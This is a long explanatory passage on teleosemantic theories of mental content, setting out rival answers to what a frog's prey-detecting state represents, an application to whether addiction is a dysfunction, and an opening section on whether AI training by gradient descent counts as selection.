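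Papineau holds that in animals with desires, a desire is a user of the signal and has a specific function. A desire for water has fulfilled its function once it gets water into the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless. A belief that guides the search for a drink can therefore be about water rather than survival. A frog's state would mean "flying insect" if the frog wanted flying insects, and "source of nutrients" if it wanted nutrients.

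Papineau doubts that frogs have desires. Research suggests that one channel of visual information guides their prey-catching, another guides them around obstacles, and a third makes them jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can affect these abilities separately. Frogs seem to have no central system that could make all this information available to a desire.

So Papineau applies the idea directly to the prey-catching system that turns the frog's head and fires its tongue. This system catches flying insects, the frog swallows them, and digestion puts nutrients into the blood. Of these effects, only catching insects is specific to the prey-catching system. If the frog fails to swallow or digest an insect, another part may have malfunctioned. He concludes that the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

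In 2003 he argued that the signal's content was indeterminate, because the signal could equally well belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or digesting prey. He now thinks it belongs to the prey-catching system, because we can divide the stomach-filling system into catching and swallowing without mentioning the signal. We need to mention it only when we divide catching into its own parts.

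Neander reached the low reading by applying the idea of a specific function to the mechanism that detects the prey, while Papineau applies it to the system that catches the prey. He says she wrongly assumed that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal's trait malfunction.

Bergman objects that Papineau has no basis for choosing "flying insects" over "non-poisonous flying insects", because the frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous insects. When the stomach fails, Papineau can say that the prey-catching system still did its job, but when the frog catches a poisonous insect, he can't attribute the failure to another system.

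Blaming the frog's surroundings doesn't help Papineau, because they are also to blame when a speck of mud flies past, and he counts that as an error. Nor can he appeal to how soon the effects occur, because when the tongue hits a harmless insect, the frog catches a small dark moving thing, an insect and a non-poisonous insect at the same moment. He excludes the speck because catching it brings the frog no benefit, but neither does catching a poisonous insect.

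His restriction explains why the content need not mention a healthy stomach or a long life. It probably also handles the case of the bat that eats the female hoverfly, because the male catches her before the bat eats her. It stops the chain of effects at the catch, but it doesn't determine which properties the thing caught must have. Even "flying insect" seems too narrow, since frogs also eat worms.

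### Kimu and snorfs

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the user's needs seem to give the wrong content. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a certain brain state in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

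On Millikan's account, the state means something like "fewer snorfs this way", because approaching red things helped the kimu only when it took them away from snorfs. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, because a kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognize one if it did. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimu would still approach it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion that Pietroski finds absurd. She asks how else a tortoise could think that there is food in a certain direction, since it cannot see whether something is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills to watch the sunrise, so seeing something red seems reason enough. Price also has trouble with the red flag. She can explain why the kimu join the crowd only by adding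 that they cannot tell that snorfs are present when something red is nearby.

Papineau thinks Pietroski's intuition depends on details that are not in the original story. We imagine that the kimu have ordinary colour vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. The content of a visual state would then have to suit all these uses. "Red" could do that, but "free of snorfs" would be no help in finding an apple. If the state only ever moves the kimu away from snorfs, however, Papineau finds it natural enough to say that it represents the danger it helps them avoid.

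This reply is good because it gives a reason for attributing "red" to some creatures and not others. It also makes content depend on how many uses a state has. Two kimu could have identical eyes and respond to the same things, yet represent different things because one also used its vision to find apples.

In Pietroski's story, the kimu's response to red spread because it kept them away from snorfs, so even someone who thinks the state represents red can agree that the function of climbing the hill is to avoid snorfs. The kimu are therefore at most a counterexample to Millikan's way of deriving contents from functions, not to the claim that selection history gives the climb a function.

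Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), doubts that we should rely on intuitions about such cases. He proposes testing empirically whether the contents a theory assigns fit scientific explanations of how frogs behave, and argues that "frog food" fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reason for doubt. On standard theories of vision, the visual system represents an object's visible features before any invisible ones, but Millikan's theory can imply that a perceptual state represents only the invisible, useful property.

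Her side can partly answer this objection, because one stage of vision can use the signals of another. In Papineau's example, the signals of an edge-detecting mechanism represent edges because later mechanisms use them, in ways suited to edges, to build representations of whole objects. Something similar could be true of toads. Two kinds of cell sensitive to a moving stripe's shape act on the T5(2) cells that help trigger the catch. The signals from the first two kinds could represent shape, while the T5(2) signal represents food because of the behaviour it guides.

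## Answers that combine or rank the candidates

Neander describes the prey by the features that trigger the frog's state, and Millikan describes it by the features that make the strike benefit the frog. Each has trouble explaining why her description should stop at that point rather than another. Other philosophers have tried to use both the prey's appearance and its food value. Some combine the candidate descriptions, and others look for a reason to rank one above the rest.

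### Small dark moving food

In 1993 the philosopher Nicholas Agar proposed that the content of the frog's state includes both the prey's appearance and its nutrients, because both helped ancestral frogs succeed. On this view, the state represents "small dark moving food" and is false when a lead pellet triggers it, because a pellet isn't food.

This fits the causal facts, since Sober's test could not rule out either property. It also gives the state exactly one content, but that is easy to achieve. Neander once remarked that a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would have no trouble with indeterminacy. Artiga, who repeats the remark in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, therefore also requires that the content not be wildly different from scientific and common-sense attributions. He and Martínez call a failure to meet this requirement the adequacy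 problem.

Artiga thinks Agar avoids indeterminacy only by running into the adequacy problem. If the content includes every property that helped, a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes represents a black, small, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. "Small dark moving food" sounds much more reasonable only because it omits other properties that helped. Freedom from infection helped the frog as surely as nutrients did, and a rule that includes "food" gives no reason to exclude "uninfected". In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte proposes testing content by its fit with scientific explanations. "Small, dark and moving" passes this test but "frog food" does not, so even the short list includes too much.

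### The mechanism and the frog

Mark Rowlands argued in 1997 that the rival descriptions apply to different things, because an evolved mechanism has two kinds of function. Its "algorithmic" function determines what the mechanism itself represents, and its "organismic" function determines what the whole animal represents. In his view, indeterminacy arises only if we attribute both contents to the same thing.

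In the frog's case, this suggests that the detection mechanism represents something small, dark and moving, while the frog represents food. When the pellet goes by, the frog is wrong even though the mechanism is right. This is no contradiction, just as a smoke alarm can respond correctly to smoke from a toaster while the family running outside wrongly thinks the house is on fire.

The division explains why both verdicts on the pellet are tempting, since nothing in the frog is broken and yet it has swallowed lead. But it replaces one range of candidates with two and gives no way to choose within either. Flies, food and uninfected food were all good for the frog as a whole. The mechanism could respond to prey only by responding to light and to a pattern on the retina, so all three remain candidates for it.

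The family that hears the alarm forms a belief about fire that is distinct from the state of the alarm, and the frog may also lack any such separate state. If Papineau is right that frogs have no central system for combining what their senses detect, the state that triggers the strike may be the only thing in the frog that could represent the prey. Both contents would then belong to one state, which Rowlands wanted to avoid.

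### How to build a peach

Martínez proposes that we construct the content from the whole list of candidates, and thinks it was a mistake to look for the right one on the list. He works this out for Democritus, an imaginary creature that eats round orange things, most of which are peaches.

Selection could favour the mechanism in Democritus's brain that detects these things only because two conditions held. First, a property the creature could detect, being orange and round, often occurred together with a property it could use, being nutritious. Second, the reproduction of peaches kept the two together for long enough, since nutritious orange things gave rise to more nutritious orange things.

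These conditions closely resemble a theory of natural kinds that the philosopher Richard Boyd developed. On Boyd's view, many kinds are "homeostatic property clusters", which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some process keeps them together. Martínez therefore identifies the content of Democritus's state with a kind, which we find as follows:

1. Start with a "seed", a set of properties whose frequent occurrence together helps to explain why selection favoured the mechanism. One detectable property and one useful property are enough.
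2. Identify the process that kept the properties in the seed together.
3. Add every other property that the same process keeps together with them.

Several processes may qualify at the second step. Suppose the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, as the Gaia hypothesis claims. That system would keep orange, nutritious things together with a core of iron and nickel far below them, and the core would become part of what Democritus represents. Martínez avoids this by choosing the most specialised process. If C(h) is the cluster that we get from process h, we choose the process s for which

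C(s) ⊆ C(h) for every qualifying process h

In words, the cluster we want lies inside all the others. Peach reproduction passes this test and Gaia does not.

The resulting cluster, called "peach" in English, includes being orange and round, being food, being free of poison and having a certain kind of DNA. If somebody shows Democritus a cardboard orange, his state is false. Starting with a different seed, such as being orange, round and free of poison, would also lead to "peach", because the same process keeps those properties together.

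Martínez's content has an advantage over Agar's because a cluster tolerates exceptions, while a conjunction is false if any one of its parts is false. A poisoned peach is still a peach, and an infertile female hoverfly is still a female hoverfly. Martínez's theory can therefore use all the properties that mattered to selection without requiring every one of them on every occasion.

Artiga objects that Martínez has no way to keep nearby causes out of the seed. Patterns of light also occurred together with peaches and helped to explain the mechanism's success, so the final cluster may be a strange mixture that no English word names. Artiga also objects that many things an animal might represent, such as redness, do not seem to be clusters of this kind. Martínez can answer this second objection because he presents his recipe as sufficient, not necessary, for having a certain content. A state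 that represents redness would then need some other explanation. The first objection is harder to answer because Martínez rejects the idea that the user's needs come first, which Millikan relies on to exclude the light.

The recipe also depends heavily on the creature's diet. If ancestral frogs had eaten only flies, the relevant process would be fly reproduction, and the frog's state would mean "fly". But frogs also eat worms, and fly reproduction does not keep worms nutritious. We could look for a broader process that covers both flies and worms, perhaps their shared evolutionary history, but the resulting cluster might include many animals that no frog could swallow. Martínez admits that there may sometimes be no smallest cluster and that the recipe would then need refining.

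He accepts that the history of Democritus's mechanism gives it indefinitely many functions of indicating things, and doubts that any theory of functions could reduce them to one while still giving the right answers about hearts, beaks and wings. So even if the recipe yields exactly one content, it does not identify which effect the mechanism is for.

### Mosquitoes, wings and nutrients

Artiga keeps Martínez's idea that the answer lies in how the candidates are related to one another. He does not require them to form a natural kind, and he starts from Millikan's account, so that light and retinal patterns drop out early. On his criterion, a state represents a set of properties S if three conditions hold:

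1. The state passes from a producer to a user. The producer has the function of producing it in certain circumstances, and the user has the function of acting in a certain way when it occurs.
2. The least detailed explanation of how past users succeeded has to mention a set of properties P, which tend to occur together.
3. S is the part of P that best explains why the properties in P occur together.

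Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire only when a small target, about one or two degrees across, moves in the right direction through the part of the visual field they cover. When they fire, the dragonfly turns to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. If we assume for now that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the first two conditions leave at least five candidates for what the neurons represent: a mosquito, something flying, something small, something nutritious and something free of poison.

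To apply the third condition, Artiga lists every pair in which the first property helps to explain the second. A mosquito's development gives it wings, so being a mosquito helps to explain why the thing can fly. It also helps to explain why the thing is small, nutritious and free of poison. By contrast, being small does not explain being nutritious, and being nutritious does not explain flying. The list of pairs is therefore

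T = {(mosquito, flying), (mosquito, small), (mosquito, nutritious), (mosquito, free of poison)}

"Mosquito" comes first in all four pairs, so the neurons represent a mosquito. Artiga concedes that wings help explain why there are mosquitoes, but adding that pair would not change the result. The broader property of being a bug explains less, because many bugs have no wings. He compares the reasoning to diagnosing cystic fibrosis, which explains a patient's inflamed lungs and infertility but is not explained by either.

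Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why an aphid is nutritious, but not why a mosquito is. No single kind of prey explains why all of these insects are nutritious, so the content becomes "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper" and so on. Artiga accepts this slightly disjunctive result and says that "bug" would be a fair approximation. The criterion likewise yields "fly" for a frog that eats only flies and a list of prey for a real frog.

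The count depends on "mosquito" being among the candidates, and it is a candidate only if an explanation of the dragonfly's past success *must* mention it. But the dragonfly gained from its meals because they were nutritious, and it could catch them because of their size and the way they flew. Their species seems to have done no more to feed the dragonfly than membership in the order Diptera did to feed the frog. Without "mosquito" on the list, none of the remaining properties explains the others. Artiga says that in such a case the content is the whole of P. The neurons would then represent something small, flying, nutritious and free of poison, which is the kind of conjunction he criticized Agar for.

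He could reply that we have to mention the species because it explains why the prey was nutritious. That takes the explanation a step further back, and nothing obvious stops us from going back another, to the genes that build a mosquito's body.

His example of honeybees avoids this difficulty. In hot weather the bees collect water and cool the nest by letting it evaporate. Being H₂O explains why what they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools the nest as it does so. On Artiga's criterion, the forager's state therefore represents water. An explanation of the cooling plausibly has to mention what the substance is, because its evaporation cools the nest. The criterion is more convincing here than in the mosquito case, where we can explain the benefit without mentioning the species.

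### Task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with functions and works towards contents. He calls an outcome a "task function" of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is robust. The system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- Producing the outcome in the past helps to explain why the system is still disposed to produce it, whether through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by keeping the organism alive. (Deliberate design also satisfies this condition, but Shea sets it aside when he explains content, because a designer already has thoughts about things.)

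One of his examples is a simple machine that moves along a line until it reaches a charging point. It gets there from different starting positions, and it carries on if somebody pushes it back. Reaching the charging point has kept its batteries full, which has kept it moving. If an earthquake in a workshop had thrown the same machine together, stopping somewhere else would count as a failure only after the machine had been recharging itself for a short time.

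The history Shea requires can therefore be short and need not involve ancestors. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping acquires the task function of making the parent smile, whatever evolution favoured. The sources of task functions can also conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and pressing it then has a task function that does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction.

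In the simplified frog, one task function of the strike is to catch a fly at a particular place. Shea holds that a state carries usable information about a condition if the condition is more or less likely when the state occurs, for a single underlying reason. The frog's state carries such information about flies, little black things and patterns on the retina. For Shea, its content is the condition whose correlation with the state explains the frog's success without relying on a further correlation.

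Little black things fail this test because the state's correlation with them helps to explain how frogs fed themselves only if we add that little black things tended to be nutritious flying objects. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the feeding directly. The pattern on the retina fails for the same reason, although the state correlates more closely with it than with flies. So a state set off by a pellet is false, even though every part of the frog is working and the frog cannot tell pellets from flies.

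Shea narrows the content further. Causal explanations leave out most details and do not list everything that might have gone wrong but didn't, so the content need not include the absence of poison or predators. Shea also excludes "something that promotes fitness" because it restates the benefit without explaining it.

Natural properties are also better suited to causal explanation than arbitrary combinations. Suppose a species of frog has eaten only three species of fly. The frog's state still represents flies, because "a fly of the first, second or third species" is poorly suited to explaining anything. For the same reason, the state does not represent "a fly near enough for its light to have reached the frog", although every fly a frog has ever caught fits that description.

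Finally, states that affect behaviour differently should usually have different contents. One cell makes the frog strike to the left and another makes it strike to the right, so each represents a fly in the direction of the strike, not merely a fly nearby. Shea also assumes that frogs use other internal states to catch other prey. If we took all these states to mean "object worth eating", we would miss the difference between them.

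Shea still counts "fly" and "flying nutritious object" as equally good candidates. He also finds no fact about whether "fly" covers only Diptera or other flying invertebrates too, so he says only that the frog represents something "flyish". He does not regard this indeterminacy as a defect, since nothing in so simple a system depends on the difference. More complex systems can have more definite contents. An animal that has learned to choose the larger of two collections, across many kinds of object, has a state that represents number. The state also correlates somewhat with the objects' total surface area, but only its correlation with number explains the animal's success across all these cases.

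Shea is right not to expect a frog to draw a zoologist's distinctions. But he relies on general facts about what causal explanations mention, and says he will not offer a theory of them. Artiga doubts that such facts narrow the content much, because good causal explanations can also mention the prey's size or the proteins in it.

Shea's own test also seems to exclude more than he allows. The correlation between the frog's internal state and flies explains why striking nourished the frog only if we add that flies are nutritious, so "fly" should fail for the same reason as "little black thing". Shea could answer that being a fly is what makes the thing nutritious, but Artiga could say the same about mosquitoes, and the reply has the same weakness in both cases. It is also unclear whether "flying" should stay, since frogs also catch worms. If one state triggers the strike at both kinds of prey,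 Shea loses his reason for separating flies from other food. The content would then be close to Millikan's "frog food".

### One pellet, five verdicts

These proposals differ more sharply over a nourishing worm than over a lead pellet. If the frog's ancestors ate only flies, the state a frog has in response to a small, dark, moving worm is true on Agar's proposal and false on Martínez's and Artiga's. The table assumes the same simplified diet and gives the verdicts for a healthy frog that strikes at a lead pellet.

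| Proposal | What is represented | Verdict on the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Agar | small dark moving food | false |
| Rowlands | by the mechanism, a small dark moving thing; by the frog, food | correct for the mechanism, false for the frog |
| Martínez | a fly, understood as a natural kind | false |
| Artiga | a fly, as the property that explains the others | false |
| Shea | something "flyish" at a certain place | false |

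## Accepting that there may be no single function

Shea leaves open whether the frog's state represents a fly or a flying nutritious object. Other philosophers accept much more indeterminacy, including about whether the strike is for hitting small dark moving things or for getting food. But "accepting indeterminacy" can mean several things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### Several true descriptions

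The mildest claim is that a trait can have several functions at once, as Neander holds about the antelope's haemoglobin. Having several functions does not make them indeterminate. If the frog's strike has two functions, a complete record of every ancestral strike, including what caused what, would show that it has both.

People also say that the right description depends on what we want to explain. Someone who asks why the kettle is on may want to hear about the switch, or about the visitors coming to tea. Both answers are true whoever asks, and what the person wants to know determines only which one is useful.

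Functional indeterminacy is a stronger claim because it denies that any fact makes one of the descriptions the correct one. The difference matters when a question seems to need a single answer, such as whether the strike at the lead pellet failed. Suppose the strike did one of the things it is for and failed at another. Neander can accept this and still use her rule about specific functions to decide whether any part malfunctioned. Someone who thinks the function is indeterminate believes there is nothing more to find out once we have listed what succeeded and what failed.

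### A description for each branch of biology

Goode and Griffiths objected that the target-of-selection argument ultimately leads to the description "fitness-enhancing thing". They proposed instead, as Artiga reports their view, that population geneticists can say that frogs detect fitness-enhancing things, ecologists that they detect flies, and neuroanatomists that they detect moving black dots. Goode and Griffiths call this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one", because the descriptions belong to different explanations and do not compete.

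Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on the observer's purposes. Fodor made the same complaint about leaving the choice to an interpreter, who here would be an ecologist or a neuroanatomist. Artiga admits that the objection won't trouble anyone who has already given up on teleosemantics.

The objection works if Goode and Griffiths mean that a biologist's interests make a description true, but not if they hold the weaker view that the frog's history makes all the descriptions true and the biologist's interests determine which one to mention. The weaker view seems right about functions, since the strike fed ancestral frogs by hitting small dark moving things whether or not anyone was studying the frogs. Applied to contents, it implies that a single state represents several things at once, which needs a separate defence.

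### Dennett's drinks machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts indeterminacy in people as well as frogs. His example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters and then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but it is correct once people in Panama have chosen the machine for that purpose. The mechanism has not changed, and Dennett thinks no deeper fact about the machine determines what its inner state means.

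He compares natural selection to the people who chose the machine. Suppose zookeepers feed a colony of frogs by flicking edible pellets past them, and after many generations none of the frogs has ever seen a fly. It would be odd to insist that the frogs' strike is still only for catching flies, but its function didn't change in any particular generation.

This shows that a function can change without changing at a definite time. But it doesn't show that the function was indeterminate between the stimulus and the benefit. "Food" and "small dark moving things" describe what the colony catches both before and after the move, and only the description "flies" has to change.

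Dennett's wider case comes from his view that attributing thoughts to a creature means making sense of its behaviour as a whole. Two interpretations might do this equally well while disagreeing about particular thoughts. Millikan replied that what selection favoured is often somewhat indeterminate, but only locally and within fairly narrow limits. Her answer lets us accept indeterminacy about the frog without accepting Dennett's view of the mind.

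### Why nobody agrees about the frog

In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, Papineau noticed that Fodor, Millikan and Neander were arguing about an example, the frog, that had no agreed answer. He suspected that nobody had firm intuitions about it because there was no fact to discover.

In his 2021 paper, Bergman turns this suspicion into an argument by considering how defenders of low and high contents might settle their disagreement. Intuitions won't settle it, because the two sides have different ones. They could ask what contents are supposed to explain, but this also leads to two answers. If a content should explain what the frog does, "fly" or "food" is better. If it should reflect what the frog can tell apart, "small dark moving thing" is better. Their disagreement is about how to weigh these two demands.

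Bergman concludes that each side has found a real standard set by the frog's history. He suggests that the frog's state has all of the proposed contents, and that the only remaining dispute is which one to call "the content". Teleosemantics already allows a state to have more than one content. Millikan thinks that some signals both describe a situation and direct a response, as a beaver's tail slap might signal danger and direct other beavers to dive.

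Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this conclusion. Physicists have argued for about a century over how to interpret quantum mechanics, but few infer that the question has no answer. Bergman's argument is stronger because the two sides can agree about what triggers the frog's state, what nourished its ancestors and what caused the strike to spread, so it is hard to see what else could make one of them right. A critic could reply that one side is wrong about the purpose of attributing contents, but would then have to show that attributing them has only one purpose.

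Bergman also answers the worry that a state with indeterminate content would represent nothing. He compares the frog's state with vague words such as "bald". There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but the word is still useful, and it doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, the possible contents of the frog's state range from "small dark moving thing" to "healthy food" but don't include lead pellets or distant helicopters. If a talking frog heard a sentence that was indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there", he argues, it would still know where to aim its tongue.

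### What an indeterminate theory must explain

Bergman returned to the subject in 2024 and proposed that we judge theories with indeterminate contents by the same standards as any others. On his definition, a theory is indeterminate if some state meets its conditions for having two or more different contents. He calls the set of all these contents the state's "indeterminacy profile", and asks whether the theory meets two criteria:

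- Theoretical adequacy: the theory accounts for the roles we expect contents to play. They set a standard of correctness, they make sense of behaviour, and they are conditions that the state indicates.
- Extensional adequacy: the theory accounts for the contents that people actually attribute.

Bergman thinks a whole profile may do better on the first criterion than any single content. Each content in the profile sets its own standard of correctness, so a state can be correct in one respect and mistaken in another, as the frog's is when it strikes at a pellet. The frog's behaviour makes more sense if an insect is passing than if a speck is, but the state is a more reliable sign of specks. He suggests recording this difference with Martínez's two measures: how often a content is true when the state occurs, and how much the frog gains when the content is true. A theorist can then report both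 figures for every content instead of choosing one.

One objection is that truth doesn't come in degrees. If a state is true or false depending on its content, and it has several contents, it may be neither simply true nor simply false. Bergman replies that being correct may not be the same as being true, and that truth may belong to each content instead of to the state. He admits that he still has to explain how we can use a sentence to call one thing true if the sentence might have several contents.

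On the second criterion, an indeterminate theory can explain why philosophers disagree, since each may have noticed a different part of the profile. The theory can less easily explain why each philosopher attributes only one content, and why scientists with no stake in the dispute do the same. Bergman borrows an idea from the philosopher Frances Egan, who regards such attributions as practical tools for research. He suggests that naming one content is a convenient shorthand, and that the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

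This restores Goode and Griffiths' division of labour while avoiding Artiga's objection, because history fixes the profile and the researcher chooses only which part of it to mention. But the simplest version of the theory also puts the image on the frog's retina in the profile, and almost nobody thinks the frog represents that. Bergman would have to accept this content or find a principled way to exclude it, and he doesn't say which he would do.

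He also gives up the claim that vagueness is the same kind of thing. His example is the sentence "my mother is tall". If its vagueness consisted in having many precise contents at once (that she is at least 179.9 cm tall, at least 180.0 cm, at least 180.1 cm, and so on), the list would have to begin and end at exact heights. But there seems to be no exact point at which a height stops being a reasonable cut-off for "tall".

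Giving the sentence several profiles does not blur the ends of the list. If it meets the conditions for the profile {P, Q} and for the profile {Q, R}, it meets the conditions for P, Q and R, so it has the single profile {P, Q, R}. Bergman now prefers an account based on Millikan's work, in which people use a word like "tall" successfully when they apply it to things close enough to some standard, and what counts as close enough is itself vague. For any exact height, it is therefore unsettled whether the word has that meaning, whereas the frog's state definitely has every content in its profile.

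Bergman can no longer use vagueness as a familiar example of what he believes about frogs, but the talking frog still shows that an indeterminate signal could be useful. Giving up that example also makes his position clearer. He believes that several descriptions of the frog's state are true together, and that no further fact makes one of them *the* content. Applied to functions, his position would be that the strike is for both hitting small dark moving things and getting food, and neither is its one real function.

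### From frogs to people

Artiga, following Carolyn Price, notes a reason to resist this view. If we accept indeterminacy in frogs, it may be hard to avoid accepting it in more complex animals, whose mental states we do think have specific contents. When I believe there is a fly in the kitchen, surely I don't just believe there is something small and dark in there, or something that would feed a frog.

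In the 1998 paper, Papineau argues that definite content requires separate beliefs and desires. He calls creatures without them "simpletons". In a simpleton, each kind of stimulus triggers a state that always leads to the same behaviour, which is how philosophers usually describe the frog. In a person, the same desire leads to different actions depending on what the person believes.

As in his later account, Papineau holds that a belief represents whatever condition ensures that the resulting behaviour satisfies the animal's desire. So if the animal shoots out its tongue because it wants a fly in particular, it believes that a fly is within reach.

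Fodor could ask why the desire is for a fly and not for survival. Papineau answers with the example of a person whose desire for food makes her lift a spoon to her mouth. If all goes well, her arm moves, the food reaches her stomach, she digests it, and she is more likely to survive and reproduce. He excludes the arm movement from what the desire is for because it depends on her beliefs. If she thought the food was in the cupboard, the same desire would make her walk across the room. He excludes digestion, survival and reproduction because the desire's specific function is only to get food into the stomach.

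He also explains why evolution didn't just make us want to reproduce. A "super-brain" would work out which action was most likely to lead to offspring, and would stop wanting ice cream as soon as it learned that eating it made offspring less likely. Our ancestors couldn't reliably work this out in time, so we evolved desires for things that usually help, such as food and shelter. We still want ice cream after we learn that it is fattening, which is evidence that we are not super-brains.

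Papineau has since changed his view of simple creatures. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he allows that their states have contents, but only relative to the biological system we regard those states as part of. By 2016 he thought the frog's state represents a flying insect, even if frogs have no desires.

Bergman objects that the 1998 answer relies on desires having definite contents of their own, which he doubts Papineau shows. He also argues that it requires too much of true beliefs. For example, I may be right that there is beer in the fridge and still not get any, because I wrongly think the fridge is unlocked.

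His own answer relies on inference instead. I can come to believe that there is a fly in the kitchen because I see it, hear it buzz in the dark or hear about it from someone else, so the belief has no single trigger, such as a small dark shape, that could be its content. I might act on the belief by covering the food, opening a window or warning a guest who hates flies, so it also has no single result whose conditions for success could be its content. All these actions are more likely to succeed if there really is a fly in the kitchen.

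A critic might say that the belief represents the whole list of possible triggers, "a small dark shape or a buzz or a report". Bergman replies that learning can change the list, as Dretske argued. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark moving things when it has just heard the pop of an airgun. If its state represented small dark moving things, the frog would have learned to miss some of them. He finds it more natural to say that the frog has become better at recognizing food. He concedes, as Schulte pointed out to him, that the state's content might instead have changed as the frog learned.

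This makes it plausible that indeterminacy doesn't automatically extend from frogs to people, but it leaves some hard cases. Papineau mentions beliefs that may be useful because they are false. If you think a fierce animal is closer than it is, you may run away sooner. He says a theory of content should ignore such uses, and Bergman needs a reason to ignore them too.

Other beliefs are about things that nobody could act on. Martínez's example is the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano while it was erupting. No creature could have used this belief to find a meal, so it is unclear how a theory based on past success gives it content. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can deal with such beliefs, but he hasn't yet shown how.

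Inference also comes in degrees. Toads learn to ignore a dummy they never get to eat, which is more than a simpleton could do but much less than a person can. If inference makes the contents of thoughts definite, it presumably does so by degrees, and some animals' thoughts will be only partly definite. That seems acceptable, and more plausible than the claim that a toad's thoughts are as precise as ours.

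### Whether addiction is a dysfunction

Indeterminate functions can cause practical difficulties in medicine, where people want to know whether something has gone wrong. On Jerome Wakefield's influential account, a mental disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", meaning that some mechanism in the person has failed to do what natural selection designed it to do, and the failure is harmful by the standards of the person's society. Only the judgment of harm depends on values, while the dysfunction is supposed to be a plain fact. This allows Wakefield to answer critics who say that psychiatrists merely use medical language to punish people for breaking social rules.

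Kern (2025), in *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis*, argues that values sometimes enter before we judge harm, when we decide whether a mechanism is dysfunctional. A mechanism with several possible functions may have failed at one but not another, and our values may determine which function we judge it by. He uses addiction as an example.

Part of his case comes from the neuroscientist Marc Lewis, who argues that addiction is a form of learning. Addiction involves the same kind of brain changes as repeatedly pursuing anything very attractive. Selection plausibly favoured the mechanisms behind these changes because they build habits around attractive goals. As with the frog and the pellet, whether the mechanisms are working properly depends on how we describe their function. They are working properly in an addicted person if their function is to build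 habits around attractive goals, but they have failed if it is to build habits around things that really are beneficial.

A related idea is that addiction results from a mismatch between the brain and its surroundings. Drugs now expose people to certain stimuli in quantities their ancestors never encountered, and the mechanisms for pleasure and desire may be responding just as they evolved to. If so, Kern thinks it is debatable whether any mechanism inside the person has failed. He suggests that social attitudes may influence our answer, since we judge methamphetamine differently from caffeine.

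Wakefield disagrees with Lewis about what follows if the brain is normal. In *Can the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Explain Why Addiction is a Medical Disorder?*, Wakefield (2017) argues that addiction is a disorder because people become sensitized to substances and other stimuli that the brain was not designed for. Discover's *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain* explains that, on his view, addiction is a medical disorder but not a brain disorder. The unfamiliar input causes the mechanisms of choice to fail, even if the brain tissue is healthy. He compares addiction to a gosling imprinting on a fox. The gosling's brain has done what goslings' brains do, but the gosling is now attached to an animal that may eat it.

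Kern reports that Wakefield is not worried about indeterminacy, because he thinks psychiatry can adopt whatever solution evolutionary biology finds. Kern agrees that psychiatry is no worse off than the rest of medicine. But Wakefield's reply helps only if biologists settle on a single function. If they conclude that a mechanism has several, psychiatrists will have several verdicts on whether addiction is a disorder.

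Some of Kern's other examples don't involve indeterminate functions. He says abstract thought helped our ancestors to cooperate and make tools but also made them dread death. But the dread didn't cause abstract thought to spread, so it isn't a candidate for its function. He also points out that there may be no sharp line between addiction and strong habit, just as some tumours are on the borderline of cancer. That is a question of how severe a condition must be before we call it a disorder, and it would arise even if every mechanism had exactly one function.

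Kern's argument is more convincing about habits and rewards, because there the same brain activity counts as success on one description and failure on another. Fagerberg and Garson could reply that a mechanism has only its most immediate function, which would settle the matter without any judgement about drug use. Kern answers that evolutionary psychiatry also needs to attribute functions further along the chain of effects, and that choosing the immediate function because it is useful for treatment would itself express a value. If so, the value might concern only what helps doctors treat people, not whether taking drugs is bad. But even that is a problem for Wakefield, because he needs the dysfunction to be a fact we can establish before consulting any values.

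## Whether training gives an AI system selected functions

Most of the traits discussed so far belong to organisms whose ancestors reproduced with varying success. An AI system's history is different. Engineers set up a single network, and a program adjusted it until its outputs improved. We need to know whether this process counts as selection before asking which goal it selected the system to pursue.

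### Adjusting the weights

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain training with an invented program called SmartCredit, which a bank uses when it decides who gets a mortgage. SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. An applicant's details go in at the top as a long list of numbers, and a credit score between 1 and 1,000 comes out at the bottom. Training repeats three steps:

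1. The network receives the details of a past applicant and produces a score.
2. The program compares this with the score that a human assessor gave the same person, and expresses the difference as an error.
3. The program changes the weights slightly, in whatever way would have made the error smaller.

The usual method for the third step is called gradient descent. Imagine a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2, the right answer is 10 and the weight is 3, so the output is 6. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 16. The slope of the error, which says how fast the error changes as the weight increases, is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. A negative slope means that a higher weight would do better. With a step size of 0.05,

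new weight = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

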